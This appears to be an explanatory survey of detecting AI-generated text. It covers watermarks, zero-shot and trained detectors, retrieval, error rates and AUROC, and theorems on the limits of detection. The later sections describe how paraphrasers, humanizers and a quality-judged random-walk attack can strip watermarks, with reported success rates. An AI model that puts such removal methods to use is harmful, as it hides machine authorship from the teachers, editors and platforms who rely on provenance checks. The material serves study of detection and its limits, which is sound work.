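# How well AI-generated text detection survives paraphrase, translation and editing

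## How AI text is detected and how mistakes are counted

AI text detection means trying to tell whether a language model wrote a text. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes by predicting how a passage will continue. Teachers want to know whether a student wrote an essay, journal editors whether a referee wrote a review, and online platforms whether a customer wrote a product review. A detector is any program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated.

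Some detectors look for a hidden signal that the model's provider placed in the text, and others rely only on the words themselves. Both kinds do best on text that comes straight from a model, but people often paraphrase, translate or correct that text, or merge it with their own writing, before others read it. How much worse a detector does on the changed text depends on how it works, and how serious the drop looks depends a good deal on which error measure a researcher reports.

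### How a language model picks the next word

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary, the full list of tokens available to it, typically holds 50,000 or more (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*). At each step the model uses the text so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

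*How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The word "sugary" has almost no chance of coming next, while "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and a random number determines which one appears. If the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.4 and "overcast" 0.3, then over many runs about four in ten would continue with "grey" and three in ten with "overcast", and few readers would care which they got.

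At some steps the model has almost no choice of next token. After "Barack", nearly all the probability falls on "Obama". Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible next tokens, and low-entropy text is hard to attribute from its wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard line of computer code, which a person and a model would finish identically, so the finished line holds no evidence about who wrote it. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, so the problem may grow as models improve.

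### Four ways to detect the result

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that a secret key can reveal. The provider replaces the ordinary random number at each step with one computed from the key and the last few tokens. The words still look random to a reader, but somebody with the key can recompute those numbers and check whether the text agrees with them more often than chance would predict. Scoring formulas differ between schemes. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, for example, the previous token determines a random "green" part of the vocabulary, the model favours green tokens, and the detector counts them. Most schemes need only the key and the program that splits text into tokens, not the model itself, so checking takes little compute. The provider can keep the check to itself or let others run it. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*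 (Souverain, 2025) lists the training data, the model's internal weights and the finished text among the other places a provider can put the signal. Wherever the signal is placed, this method detects only output from providers that chose to mark it. A missing watermark does not prove that a human wrote the text, because it could come from another company's model with a different key or none. The signal is also weak in short passages and in those where the next word is easy to predict.

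A zero-shot detector uses a language model's own probabilities and learns from no labelled examples. The simplest version, which is older than ChatGPT, averages the log probability that a model assigns to each token of a passage. Models tend to produce text that models find probable, while people make less predictable choices, so a high average suggests that a machine wrote the passage. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) refined this by comparing a passage with slightly reworded versions of itself, and *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities of two closely related models. Anyone with an open language model that gives out its probabilities, and some human writing on which to set a cut-off, can run such a detector without help from the company whose model wrote the text. These detectors are weakened because the user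 rarely knows which model wrote the passage and has to score it with a different one. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) found that the results of two leading zero-shot detectors changed noticeably when the 2019 model GPT-2 supplied the probabilities. The paper took this as some evidence that such detectors need newer models inside them as the writing models improve.

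A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from texts labelled "human" or "AI". Its makers usually start with an existing language model such as RoBERTa, which is built to analyze text rather than generate it, and adjust it until it can tell the two kinds of text apart. GPTZero and Pangram are commercial examples. Anyone with access to a detector can paste in a text, but building one takes a large and varied collection of labelled writing. Results are excellent when the texts being tested resemble that collection, as *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes, and worse on topics or models missing from it. The makers therefore have to keep retraining as new models come out. They also have to find text that is certainly human, which gets harder each year as AI writing spreads over the web. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained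 a classifier using the output of 34 models but withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Retrieval checks a text against a log of a model's past outputs instead of looking for statistical patterns. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The provider stores everything its model writes, searches the log for the closest match to a text, and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a set threshold. Because the search compares content, a reworded passage can still match. Only the provider can run the search, because only the provider has the log. Krishna and colleagues estimated that logging ChatGPT would take only about five terabytes a month. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage, because a public query service would search every user's answers. The method cannot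 cover open models, which people download and run on their own machines, where no log exists. False matches also become more common as the log grows, because some of the billions of stored answers will resemble an honest student's essay on a common topic.

Watermarking and retrieval require the AI provider to mark or store text when it is generated, while zero-shot and trained detectors can be applied to any text.

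### What can happen to a text on the way

Word substitution, the smallest change, replaces single words with synonyms and leaves the sentences otherwise intact. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but changes the wording and often the sentence structure, and either a person or a second model can do it. Back-translation translates a text into another language and then back into the original, which changes many words without anyone choosing the individual changes. Human editing covers any change a person makes by hand to an AI draft, from moving a comma to rewriting a page. Mixing combines human-written and model-written passages in one document.

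An experiment on paraphrase has to show that the meaning survived, otherwise the finding would be trivial. Krishna and colleagues checked this with a program that scores how similar two passages are in meaning. Pairs of published human translations of the same paragraph of a novel averaged 0.76, and random pairs of paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09. They counted a machine paraphrase as faithful if it scored above the human average. That bar is reasonable, but a machine score is only a proxy for a reader's judgement, so they added a human evaluation.

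How much a change weakens detection depends on the detector. A watermark depends on exact sequences of tokens. If a scheme computes each random number from the previous token, changing one word disturbs the evidence at two positions, its own and the next. SynthID-Text, the watermark that Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google, uses the four preceding tokens in their experiments, so one changed token can disturb up to five positions. If the watermarked model itself paraphrases or translates a text, the result carries a fresh watermark. Anthropic states, for example, that a translation by Claude carries Claude's mark because Claude chose every word.

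Some people rewrite AI text to evade detection, and commercial services called humanizers do this for them. But people also paraphrase, translate and polish for ordinary reasons, and the motive can't be determined from the text. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the essay carries a full watermark even though every idea is the student's. If the same student writes in English and asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can be present only in the few corrected words, which are probably too few for it to be detected. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

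*ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a test collection, separates the question of whether a person or a model supplied the content from the question of which one produced the final wording. Most earlier tests combined the two. Perrone and Romano took 1,800 human texts (news, short stories and web pages) and used four small open models to make three further versions of each. A model wrote freely on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote its own free text. They treat the rewritten human text as a plausible case of assisted writing, such as a journalist using a model to revise a rough draft, and they avoided asking the models to escape detection.

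Whether a detector should flag such a text is a judgment about what counts as AI-written. Tufts and colleagues ran a similar test, in which models rewrote human answers for clarity and professionalism, and detectors that had done well before did notably worse. They were unsure whether to call that a failure, because they thought the model had only improved readability and contributed no new ideas. A teacher who bans all AI use would count an unflagged text as a miss, while one who allows help with language would count it as correct. Any error rate for edited text therefore depends on the definition used, and studies do not all use the same one.

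### Thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the detector flags a text. That cut-off is the threshold. Write $D(s)$ for the score of text $s$ and $\gamma$ for the threshold. The detector flags $s$ when $D(s) \ge \gamma$. Two rates then describe its behaviour, here in the form that *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses:

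$$\mathrm{TPR}_\gamma = \Pr[D(s) \ge \gamma \mid s \text{ is AI-written}], \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_\gamma = \Pr[D(s) \ge \gamma \mid s \text{ is human-written}].$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI texts that the detector catches. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a text lowers both rates, so the detector makes fewer false accusations but misses more AI text. Souverain argues that the choice between these errors is partly moral, since it sets how many false accusations a school or publisher will accept in order to catch AI text.

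A TPR means very little without its FPR, because a program that flags every text has a TPR of 100%. Researchers therefore often report TPR at a fixed FPR of 1%. They score a set of human texts, set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it, and measure the share of AI texts that also score above it. Krishna and colleagues used 1% but noted that even this is "likely too high in practice". Hans and colleagues used 0.01%, or one human text in ten thousand, the lowest rate they could measure properly with their computing budget.

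The size of the human sample affects how stable the threshold is. Tufts and colleagues used 500 human texts for each task, so at a 1% FPR the threshold depends on the five or so that look most like machine text, and a different sample of 500 could move it. When Krishna and colleagues set the threshold on half of their human texts and tested it on the other half, the FPR came out between 0.8% and 1.2%. That is close enough for most purposes, but both halves came from the same source, which makes it easier to keep the FPR near 1%.

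### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Many papers report the AUROC, a single number that does not depend on a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

AUROC gives equal weight to all parts of the curve, including those where the detector flags a third or a half of all human writers and nobody would use it. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) objects to this and proposes a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low FPRs. In a hypothetical case where 2% of human texts score higher than every AI text and the other 98% score lower than every AI text, a random AI text outranks a random human text 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold with a 1% FPR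 has to sit among those top-scoring human texts, above every AI text, so the detector catches no AI text.

Detectors with the same average accuracy can differ in usefulness. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) compares a hypothetical detector that identifies 1% of AI texts with certainty and guesses on the rest with one that is right 50.5% of the time on everything. Someone who needs to be sure before acting can use the first detector on the few texts it recognises, but can't use the second at all.

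Real detectors show the same thing less starkly. In 2024, Tufts and colleagues ran seven of them on seven writing tasks. A zero-shot detector named LogRank reached an AUROC of 0.78 and Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, reached 0.84, but at 1% FPR LogRank caught 9% of the AI texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 49%. On one task, a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught fewer than 20%. AUROC predicted TPR best at FPRs between 40% and 60%.

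Rewriting can lower a detector's TPR at a strict threshold much more than its AUROC. In the 2026 tests by Perrone and Romano, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.990 on text straight from a model and 0.874 on human text that a model had rewritten, while its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 91.2% to 30.8%. The TPR matters more to a teacher or an editor, who will only act on a strict threshold, so AUROC by itself is weak evidence that a detector works on rewritten text.

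### What the rates mean for 1,000 essays

A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know how likely the flag is to be wrong. That depends on the share of essays that are AI-written as well as on the TPR and FPR. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% flags 80 of those 100 and 9 of the 900 human essays. So 9 of its 89 flags are wrong, about 10%.

Now suppose all 100 AI essays are rewritten in a way that cuts the TPR to 20%. The detector then catches 20 of them. The 900 human essays haven't changed, so it still flags the same 9 people.

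| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays caught (of 100) | 80 | 20 |
| Human writers wrongly flagged (of 900) | 9 | 9 |
| Total flags | 89 | 29 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 10% | about 31% |
| Share of all essays judged correctly | 97.1% | 91.1% |

Rewriting thus does harm beyond letting AI essays through. It makes each remaining flag less trustworthy, and the cost of that falls on people who did not use AI. With $\pi$ for the share of essays that are AI-written, the general formula is

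$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

A smaller $\pi$ has the same effect as a smaller TPR. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, the original detector would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag about 10, so more than half of its flags would be wrong even if no essay had been rewritten.

The bottom row of the table is plain accuracy, which hides nearly all of this. A program that never flagged an essay would score 90%. *Glimpse* (2024), which presents a zero-shot method, notes that accuracy works well only when the two classes are equal in size, which they seldom are in a classroom.

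### When 1% is not really 1%

The essay example assumes that the 1% FPR holds for those 900 writers. Zero-shot and trained detectors can't guarantee this, because their makers measure the FPR on a sample and other writing may differ. Watermarks have had a better reputation because the designer knows how the random numbers are generated and can calculate how often human text would match them by chance. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested whether the actual rate matches the calculated one. They drew 1,000 random keys for each watermark, set the target FPR at 1% and ran the detectors on up to 10,000 unwatermarked texts from each of twelve collections.

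The first problem is that the usual guarantee is an average over all possible keys, while a provider picks one key and keeps it. If 90% of keys never flagged a human text and the other 10% flagged one in ten, the average would be exactly 1%, but a provider with an unlucky key would wrongly flag ten times as many texts as it advertises. The measured differences between keys were smaller. For three well-known schemes, including the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, about 10% of keys had a false positive rate above 1.5% on ordinary web text and on computer code. These differences come from common phrases. If a key happens to put many frequent word pairs on the green side, human texts that use those pairs score a little too high.

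Some designers avoid the calculation and set the threshold for their one key on a sample of human text, much as the makers of trained detectors do. This corrects for unlucky keys, but the threshold may not hold on text unlike the sample. Dao and colleagues set SynthID-Text's main published detector to a 1% false positive rate on web pages, and it behaved as intended on similar pages. On Python code, all 1,000 keys exceeded 1.5%, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unwatermarked files. These results apply only to the published version, as Google has not published the exact detector it runs. Code is also an extreme departure from web prose. Across the collections tested, the detector stayed on target on roughly half but missed the target on the others for practically every key. That is a high failure rate, given that these public texts are probably less varied than those a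 detector is used on in practice.

Watermarks with a calculable error rate can be repaired by running the test at a nominal FPR of 0.0025%, which is 0.5% times 0.5%. If more than 0.5% of keys had a true FPR above 0.5%, the average over all keys would exceed the guaranteed 0.0025%. So at least 99.5% of keys have a true FPR of 0.5% or less, and the chance of getting a key above that limit plus the chance of a false flag under any other key is at most 1%. In the tests, no key of any repaired watermark had an FPR above 1.5%. The stricter threshold also lowers the TPR. On passages of 1,000 tokens, it fell only from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green-list scheme, but from 99.4% to 89.4% for GaussMark, which hides its key in the model's weights, and the loss grows as passages get shorter. SynthID-Text's main detector cannot use this repair because it has no calculated error rate.

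## What theory says about the limits of detection

An experiment can show that one detector fails on one kind of rewritten text, but not whether a better detector would have done well. Several groups of computer scientists have tried to answer this with theorems that cover every possible detector or every possible watermark. Each theorem depends on assumptions about how people write and how a text changes before it reaches the reader. Most of the disagreement is about whether those assumptions fit real documents.

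### A ceiling for every detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are. Pick any collection of texts $E$, such as all essays that contain the word "tapestry". An AI model has some probability of producing a text in $E$, and human writers have another. TV is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any choice of $E$ can produce:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) = \max_E \left| \Pr_{s \sim M}[s \in E] - \Pr_{s \sim H}[s \in E] \right|,$$

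where $M$ stands for the AI texts and $H$ for the human ones. TV is 0 when both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 when they have no text in common.

A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a collection of texts, namely the ones it flags. An AI text falls in that collection with a probability equal to the TPR, and a human text with a probability equal to the FPR, so the gap between the two rates can't exceed TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC. The ROC curve has to stay below the line $\mathrm{TPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{TV}$, and it can't rise above 1. Writing $x$ for the FPR, the largest possible area under it is

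$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + \mathrm{TV},\, 1)\, dx = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. At a 1% false positive rate, the kind of strict threshold a teacher would need, no detector could catch more than 21% of the AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89. These limits also apply to detectors that nobody has invented yet, because the theorem holds however a detector works.

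Real pairs of sources may not reach the ceiling. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that for any kind of human writing one can construct an artificial AI source for which some detector reaches it. Chakraborty and colleagues, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, claimed that the best detector, which compares a text's probability under the AI source with its probability under the human one, reaches the ceiling for every pair of sources. Their proof, however, covers only one threshold, at which TPR exceeds FPR by exactly TV. At other thresholds, the detector's ROC curve can fall below the one that gives the ceiling. Because the best detector's curve is concave, that one point guarantees an AUROC of at least $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. At a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC therefore lies between 0.60 and 0.68.

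### The reply: collect more text

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the inequality but think people draw too pessimistic a conclusion from it. A detector seldom has to judge a single sentence. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts, and small differences from human writing are easier to detect across that many posts.

Suppose a stylistic sign, such as a turn of phrase, appears in 30% of AI sentences and 10% of human sentences, and the two sources don't differ in any other way. The total variation distance (TV) for a single sentence is then 0.2. A detector that flags every sentence with the sign is useless because it catches only 30% of AI sentences and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. In texts of 100 independent sentences, the sign will appear in about 10 sentences if the text is human and about 30 if it is AI. Flagging texts with 18 or more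 such sentences catches more than 99% of the AI texts and wrongly flags about 1% of the human texts.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If $\delta$ is the TV for one sentence and a text has $n$ independent sentences, the TV for the whole text is at least $1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the TV is at least 0.73, which raises the AUROC ceiling from 0.68 for one sentence to at least 0.96. A standard inequality based on a different measure of overlap between two sources removes the factor of 2, giving a TV of at least $1 - e^{-2}$, about 0.86, and a ceiling of at least 0.99. The ceiling is only an upper limit, but a TV of 0.86 also guarantees that the best possible detector has an AUROC of at least 0.93.

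The amount of text sufficient for detection grows as $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the gap between AI and human sentences. If a new model halves that gap, a detector may need four times as much text. A long report has enough text to allow for this, but a 150-word answer doesn't.

Their experiments support this. A simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 when given two passages from the same source, against 0.73 with one. Paraphrasing reduced the performance of a detector trained by OpenAI by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. They also estimated that the best possible detector's AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.97 when it uses six-word sequences instead of single words. The estimate for six-word sequences is probably too high. With 500 human passages from each of two collections, almost every six-word sequence appears only once, so two samples would look very different even if the same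 person had written both.

### Sentences in one document are not independent

Sadasivan and colleagues answered that sentences in a document depend on one another, and that a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times. This is a good objection, and a small change to the example of the stylistic sign shows how much dependence can weaken detection.

The sign could still appear in 10% of human sentences on average but at different rates for different people. In this example, one writer in five uses it in 30% of sentences, as the AI does, and the other four use it in 5%. The TV for a single sentence is still 0.2. Longer texts make it easier to tell the AI from the writers who use the sign less, but not from those who use it at the AI's rate. As texts get longer, the best possible AUROC approaches 0.90. However, any detector that catches a given share of AI texts must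 also flag the same share of texts by the writers who match the AI. Because they are a fifth of all writers, a detector with a 1% FPR can catch at most 5% of AI texts, at any length.

A document comes from one person with one set of habits, so its sentences are not independent draws from human writing as a whole. The reply by Chakraborty and colleagues, which assumes they are, therefore works for a long text only if few individual writers closely resemble the model. We can't tell whether that is true from their theorem or from the average difference between AI and human sentences.

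They also proved a version of the theorem for dependent sentences. It divides a text into independent groups, such as paragraphs on one topic. Inside a group, each sentence depends on the earlier ones with a strength $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With groups of $c$ sentences, the proof needs $\rho(1 - 1/c) < \delta/2$. For paragraphs of five sentences and $\delta = 0.2$, $\rho$ has to be below 0.125. If it is higher, the theorem gives no guarantee at any length, though detection might still work. This version also treats paragraphs by the same author as independent, which is the assumption that fails for the fifth writer.

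*Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) points out that models write many sentences that a person would write identically, such as "Thank you for your letter". If a share $\alpha$ of the sentences is human-like, the main term in the paper's formula for the number of sentences a detector needs is proportional to $1/((1-\alpha)^2\delta^2)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ a detector needs four times as many sentences as at $\alpha = 0$. A detector that could skip the human-like half would need only twice as many, and Wu and colleagues use this idea to improve existing detectors by filtering out the sentences that look most human. They found human-like sentences by searching for exact matches between AI and human texts, which gives only a minimum for $\alpha$. The same arithmetic applies if a person wrote that share of the document.

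### Is AI text becoming more like human text?

The AUROC theorem leads to a pessimistic forecast only if TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and offer two experiments to support it. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks had a smaller TV from the source. In the second, they compared the output of the four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it had learned from. There are far too many possible texts to calculate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. TV measured this way fell as the model grew.

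This is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Sorting words into five groups discards most of the differences between two texts and can only lower the measured TV, so the texts themselves may differ much more than the sequences of groups do. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text. Developers train modern assistants further to give answers that people rate highly, and there is no reason why this should bring their style closer to that of an average person. Chakraborty and colleagues make the related point that human writing is so varied that a single model would have trouble matching all of it.

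The theorem also gives a minimum for TV from any detector's measured performance, since TPR minus FPR never exceeds TV. For example, Fast-DetectGPT's TPR of 91.2% at 1% FPR in the tests by Perrone and Romano implies a TV of at least about 0.90 between unedited AI texts and human ones. The models were small, but the result makes it unlikely that ordinary AI prose had already become indistinguishable from human prose.

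The same detector's AUROC of 0.874 on human texts that a model had rewritten implies a TV of at least 0.5, and the true value could be much higher. When a detector does worse after rewriting, either the texts have become more alike or rewriting has removed the particular clue the detector relied on. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

The forecast is more plausible when someone is trying to avoid detection. Sadasivan and colleagues stress that $H$ can stand for the writing of one person or group and $M$ for a model trained to imitate them. The mathematics allows such a model to reach a small TV.

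### Watermarks and the paraphraser

The bound by itself does not rule out reliable detection of watermarked text. A watermarked model's texts nearly always score high under the secret key and human texts almost never do, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is close to 1, and so is the ceiling on detector performance. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore apply the bound to watermarked text after a second model, without the watermark, has paraphrased it.

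Let $s$ be a watermarked passage. Write $R_M(s)$ for the texts with the same meaning that the paraphraser might produce, and $R_H(s)$ for those that people might produce. Then for any watermark

$$\Pr_{t \sim R_M(s)}[t \text{ is flagged}] \;\le\; \Pr_{t \sim R_H(s)}[t \text{ is flagged}] + \mathrm{TV}(R_M(s), R_H(s)).$$

If a paraphraser writes much as people do, with a total variation distance of 0.1 between its text and theirs, a watermark detector that flags 1% of human versions can flag at most 11% of the paraphrases. The provider could lower the threshold to catch more paraphrases, but would then flag more people who wrote on the same subject.

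The inequality is correct, but nobody knows the total variation distance between a real paraphraser's output and human writing. A paraphraser that copies phrases from the watermarked passage keeps part of the watermark, so its output differs from what people would write from scratch. The result therefore describes a perfect paraphraser, and experiments such as the repeated paraphrasing by Sadasivan and colleagues are needed to measure how close a real one comes.

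Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a technical objection to this approach. A computer calculates its "random" numbers from a short starting value called a seed, so a model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a person would almost never write one of them. Strictly speaking, TV is then almost 1 even without a watermark, and the bound places almost no limit on detection. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no practical program could exploit this without knowing the seed. They proved that the original bound holds, with a negligible correction, for any detector that runs in a reasonable time. With a watermark, the detector does have the equivalent of the seed.

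### Why no watermark can survive every attack

Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a text, but a person who wants to remove a watermark may not need to. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) starts from the example of a student with a watermarked essay, who could use any other essay that would get the same grade.

They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without clearly damaging the quality of the text. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, for instance edits to a limited share of the words. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks if two assumptions hold:

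- **A judge of quality.** The attacker can find out how good a text is as an answer to the original prompt, at least up to the level of the watermarked model's own answers.
- **Small changes that mix well.** The attacker can make random small changes, and each has at least some fixed probability $\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$ of keeping the quality. A long enough series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and after enough of them the starting point no longer matters.

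The proof treats all possible answers as points and connects two of them if one small change turns the first into the second. The attacker starts at the watermarked answer and moves at random along these connections, taking a step only if the judge finds no loss of quality. The mixing time is the number of steps needed before the current answer is practically independent of the starting one.

The attacker's judge and small changes don't depend on the secret key, so only the starting text is connected to it. Once the final text no longer depends on the starting text, it is also independent of the key. By definition, the watermark flags such a text with a probability of at most $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$, its false-positive rate, averaged over keys. The attack therefore succeeds with a probability of about $1 - \epsilon_{\text{pos}}$, and a provider can reduce that only by accepting more false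 positives.

The main version of the theorem guarantees about half of that, $(1 - \epsilon_{\text{pos}})/2$, because it assumes good mixing only among answers at least as good as the median. For a watermark with a 10% FPR, that is a success rate of 45%. An extended version, which also assumes mixing among weaker answers, guarantees a rate arbitrarily close to $1 - \epsilon_{\text{pos}}$. The number of attempted changes is at most proportional to the longest mixing time divided by $\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$. The attacker doesn't need the key or need to know which watermark the provider uses.

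Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on three published watermarks in 200-token news passages from Llama 2, an open model released in 2023. For the green-list scheme, the average score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, just below the cut-off for a 5% FPR. They had chosen the number of steps to bring the average below that cut-off. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to +1. Its average ratings were between −0.07 and −0.09, but these cover only the texts on which the attack had succeeded. When the weaker model that proposed the changes wrote whole passages by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time, so the attack depended on its judge to preserve quality.

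### Where the two assumptions may fail

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking a text is easier than writing it, and that the watermarked model itself can act as judge. This is easy to accept for a school essay but less clear for a long technical report, because a judge may miss a small change that makes a calculation wrong, and such errors would accumulate over thousands of steps. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumption to become easier to meet as models improve, and progress since 2023 supports this.

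The second assumption is harder to check. Two good essays may argue opposite positions, and a text halfway between them would contradict itself. If every path between them passes through bad essays, the attacker can't get from one to the other. The theorem also puts no limit on the mixing time, which could be enormous for long documents. In practice an attacker only has to reach enough good essays to lose the watermark, and the experiment suggests that this can happen well before full mixing, though the proof doesn't cover that case.

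Some prompts allow no small changes to the answer, such as a request for the solution of a set of equations in a fixed format. Zhang and colleagues answer that a watermark is impossible there too, since it needs many good answers to choose from. That is right, but the attack needs slightly more than a watermark does, because small changes must also connect those answers.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker needs to preserve only the text's quality. A company that has a model translate a contract needs that particular contract, not another document of equal quality. If every step of the attack must preserve the meaning, the final text keeps the meaning of the original. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a watermark in the choice of content, such as which examples or arguments the model uses, could survive. Watermarks in the wording don't have this protection, because the attack's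 small changes alter the wording.

Zhang and colleagues think watermarks can still be useful despite their result. A weak watermark makes cheating less convenient and can help developers keep AI text out of the training data for new models.

### Watermarks that nobody can see without the key

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) uses cryptography to examine whether a provider can watermark text without noticeably changing the model's output. It defines a watermark as undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, however many times it queries the model. Such a watermark causes no loss of quality that an efficient program could measure, because measuring the loss would distinguish the two models.

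Many well-known watermarking schemes are detectable. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) notes that this is true of any watermark that distorts the model's probabilities, and classifies the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues and three other schemes as detectable. A watermark can be detectable even when each answer on its own follows the model's probabilities exactly. If the provider uses the same list of random numbers for every answer, certain words will come first too often across many answers.

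The construction by Christ and colleagues avoids such repetition. The model chooses the first words of a stretch of text with ordinary randomness, until the text is so unpredictable that it will almost certainly never occur again. The software then combines that opening with the key to calculate the random numbers for the words that follow. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that the need for an unpredictable opening is unavoidable, because Christ and colleagues proved that no undetectable watermark can work on text that is too predictable.

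This watermark survives cropping. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) restates the guarantee that the detector finds the mark in any unaltered stretch with enough entropy. The detector would therefore still find it if a student copied three paragraphs from a long answer. But if an editor changes a single word in the opening of a stretch, the detector's calculation gives different numbers and the evidence in that stretch disappears. Light editing spread evenly over a text could therefore remove all the evidence.

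### Codes that look random and correct errors

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found a way for a watermark to tolerate changes inside the text. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. That structure normally makes the message look less random, but a watermark has to look completely random to anyone without the key. Christ and Gunn built codes that can correct errors and still look random without the key.

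Their explanation treats text as a string of bits, which works for any text because every token has a binary number. The model normally flips a virtual coin to choose each bit. The software takes the flips from a codeword instead, and chooses the text so that each bit tends to agree with its flip while the model's probabilities stay the same. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, the bit can simply copy the flip. If the model gives 1 a probability of 0.9, the bit has to be 1 most of the time whatever the flip was, and the two agree only 60% of the time. The finished text is therefore a damaged copy of the codeword even before anyone edits it, and in predictable text this damage alone uses up most of the errors the code can tolerate.

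In a code of the kind that Christ and Gunn use, the secret key is a list of small groups of positions. In a clean codeword every group contains an even number of 1s, whereas in unrelated text this is true of only about half the groups. If each bit flips independently with probability $p$, a group of $t$ positions is still even with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1 - 2p)^t}{2}.$$

The detector counts even groups and flags the text if clearly more than half are even. The formula shows that this works in principle for any $p$ below one half, but that the signal fades quickly as $p$ rises. With groups of ten, 55.4% are even when 10% of bits are wrong, but only 50.05% when 25% are wrong. To catch 90% of marked texts at a 1% FPR, a detector would need roughly 1,100 groups in the first case and more than 13 million in the second, far more than an essay contains. The signal fades more slowly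 with smaller groups, but they make the pattern easier for outsiders to find.

In Christ and Gunn's theorem, "robust" means that the watermark survives cropping, random substitutions at any constant rate below one half, and random deletions at any constant rate below one, provided the text is long enough and contains enough entropy. The theorem assumes that each substitution or deletion happens independently of the others, which isn't the case when a person rewrites one paragraph and leaves the rest alone, or when a paraphraser rewords the text. The claim that outsiders can't detect the watermark rests on the assumption that no computer can solve certain problems about noisy equations in reasonable time. Cryptographers widely accept this assumption but haven't proved it.

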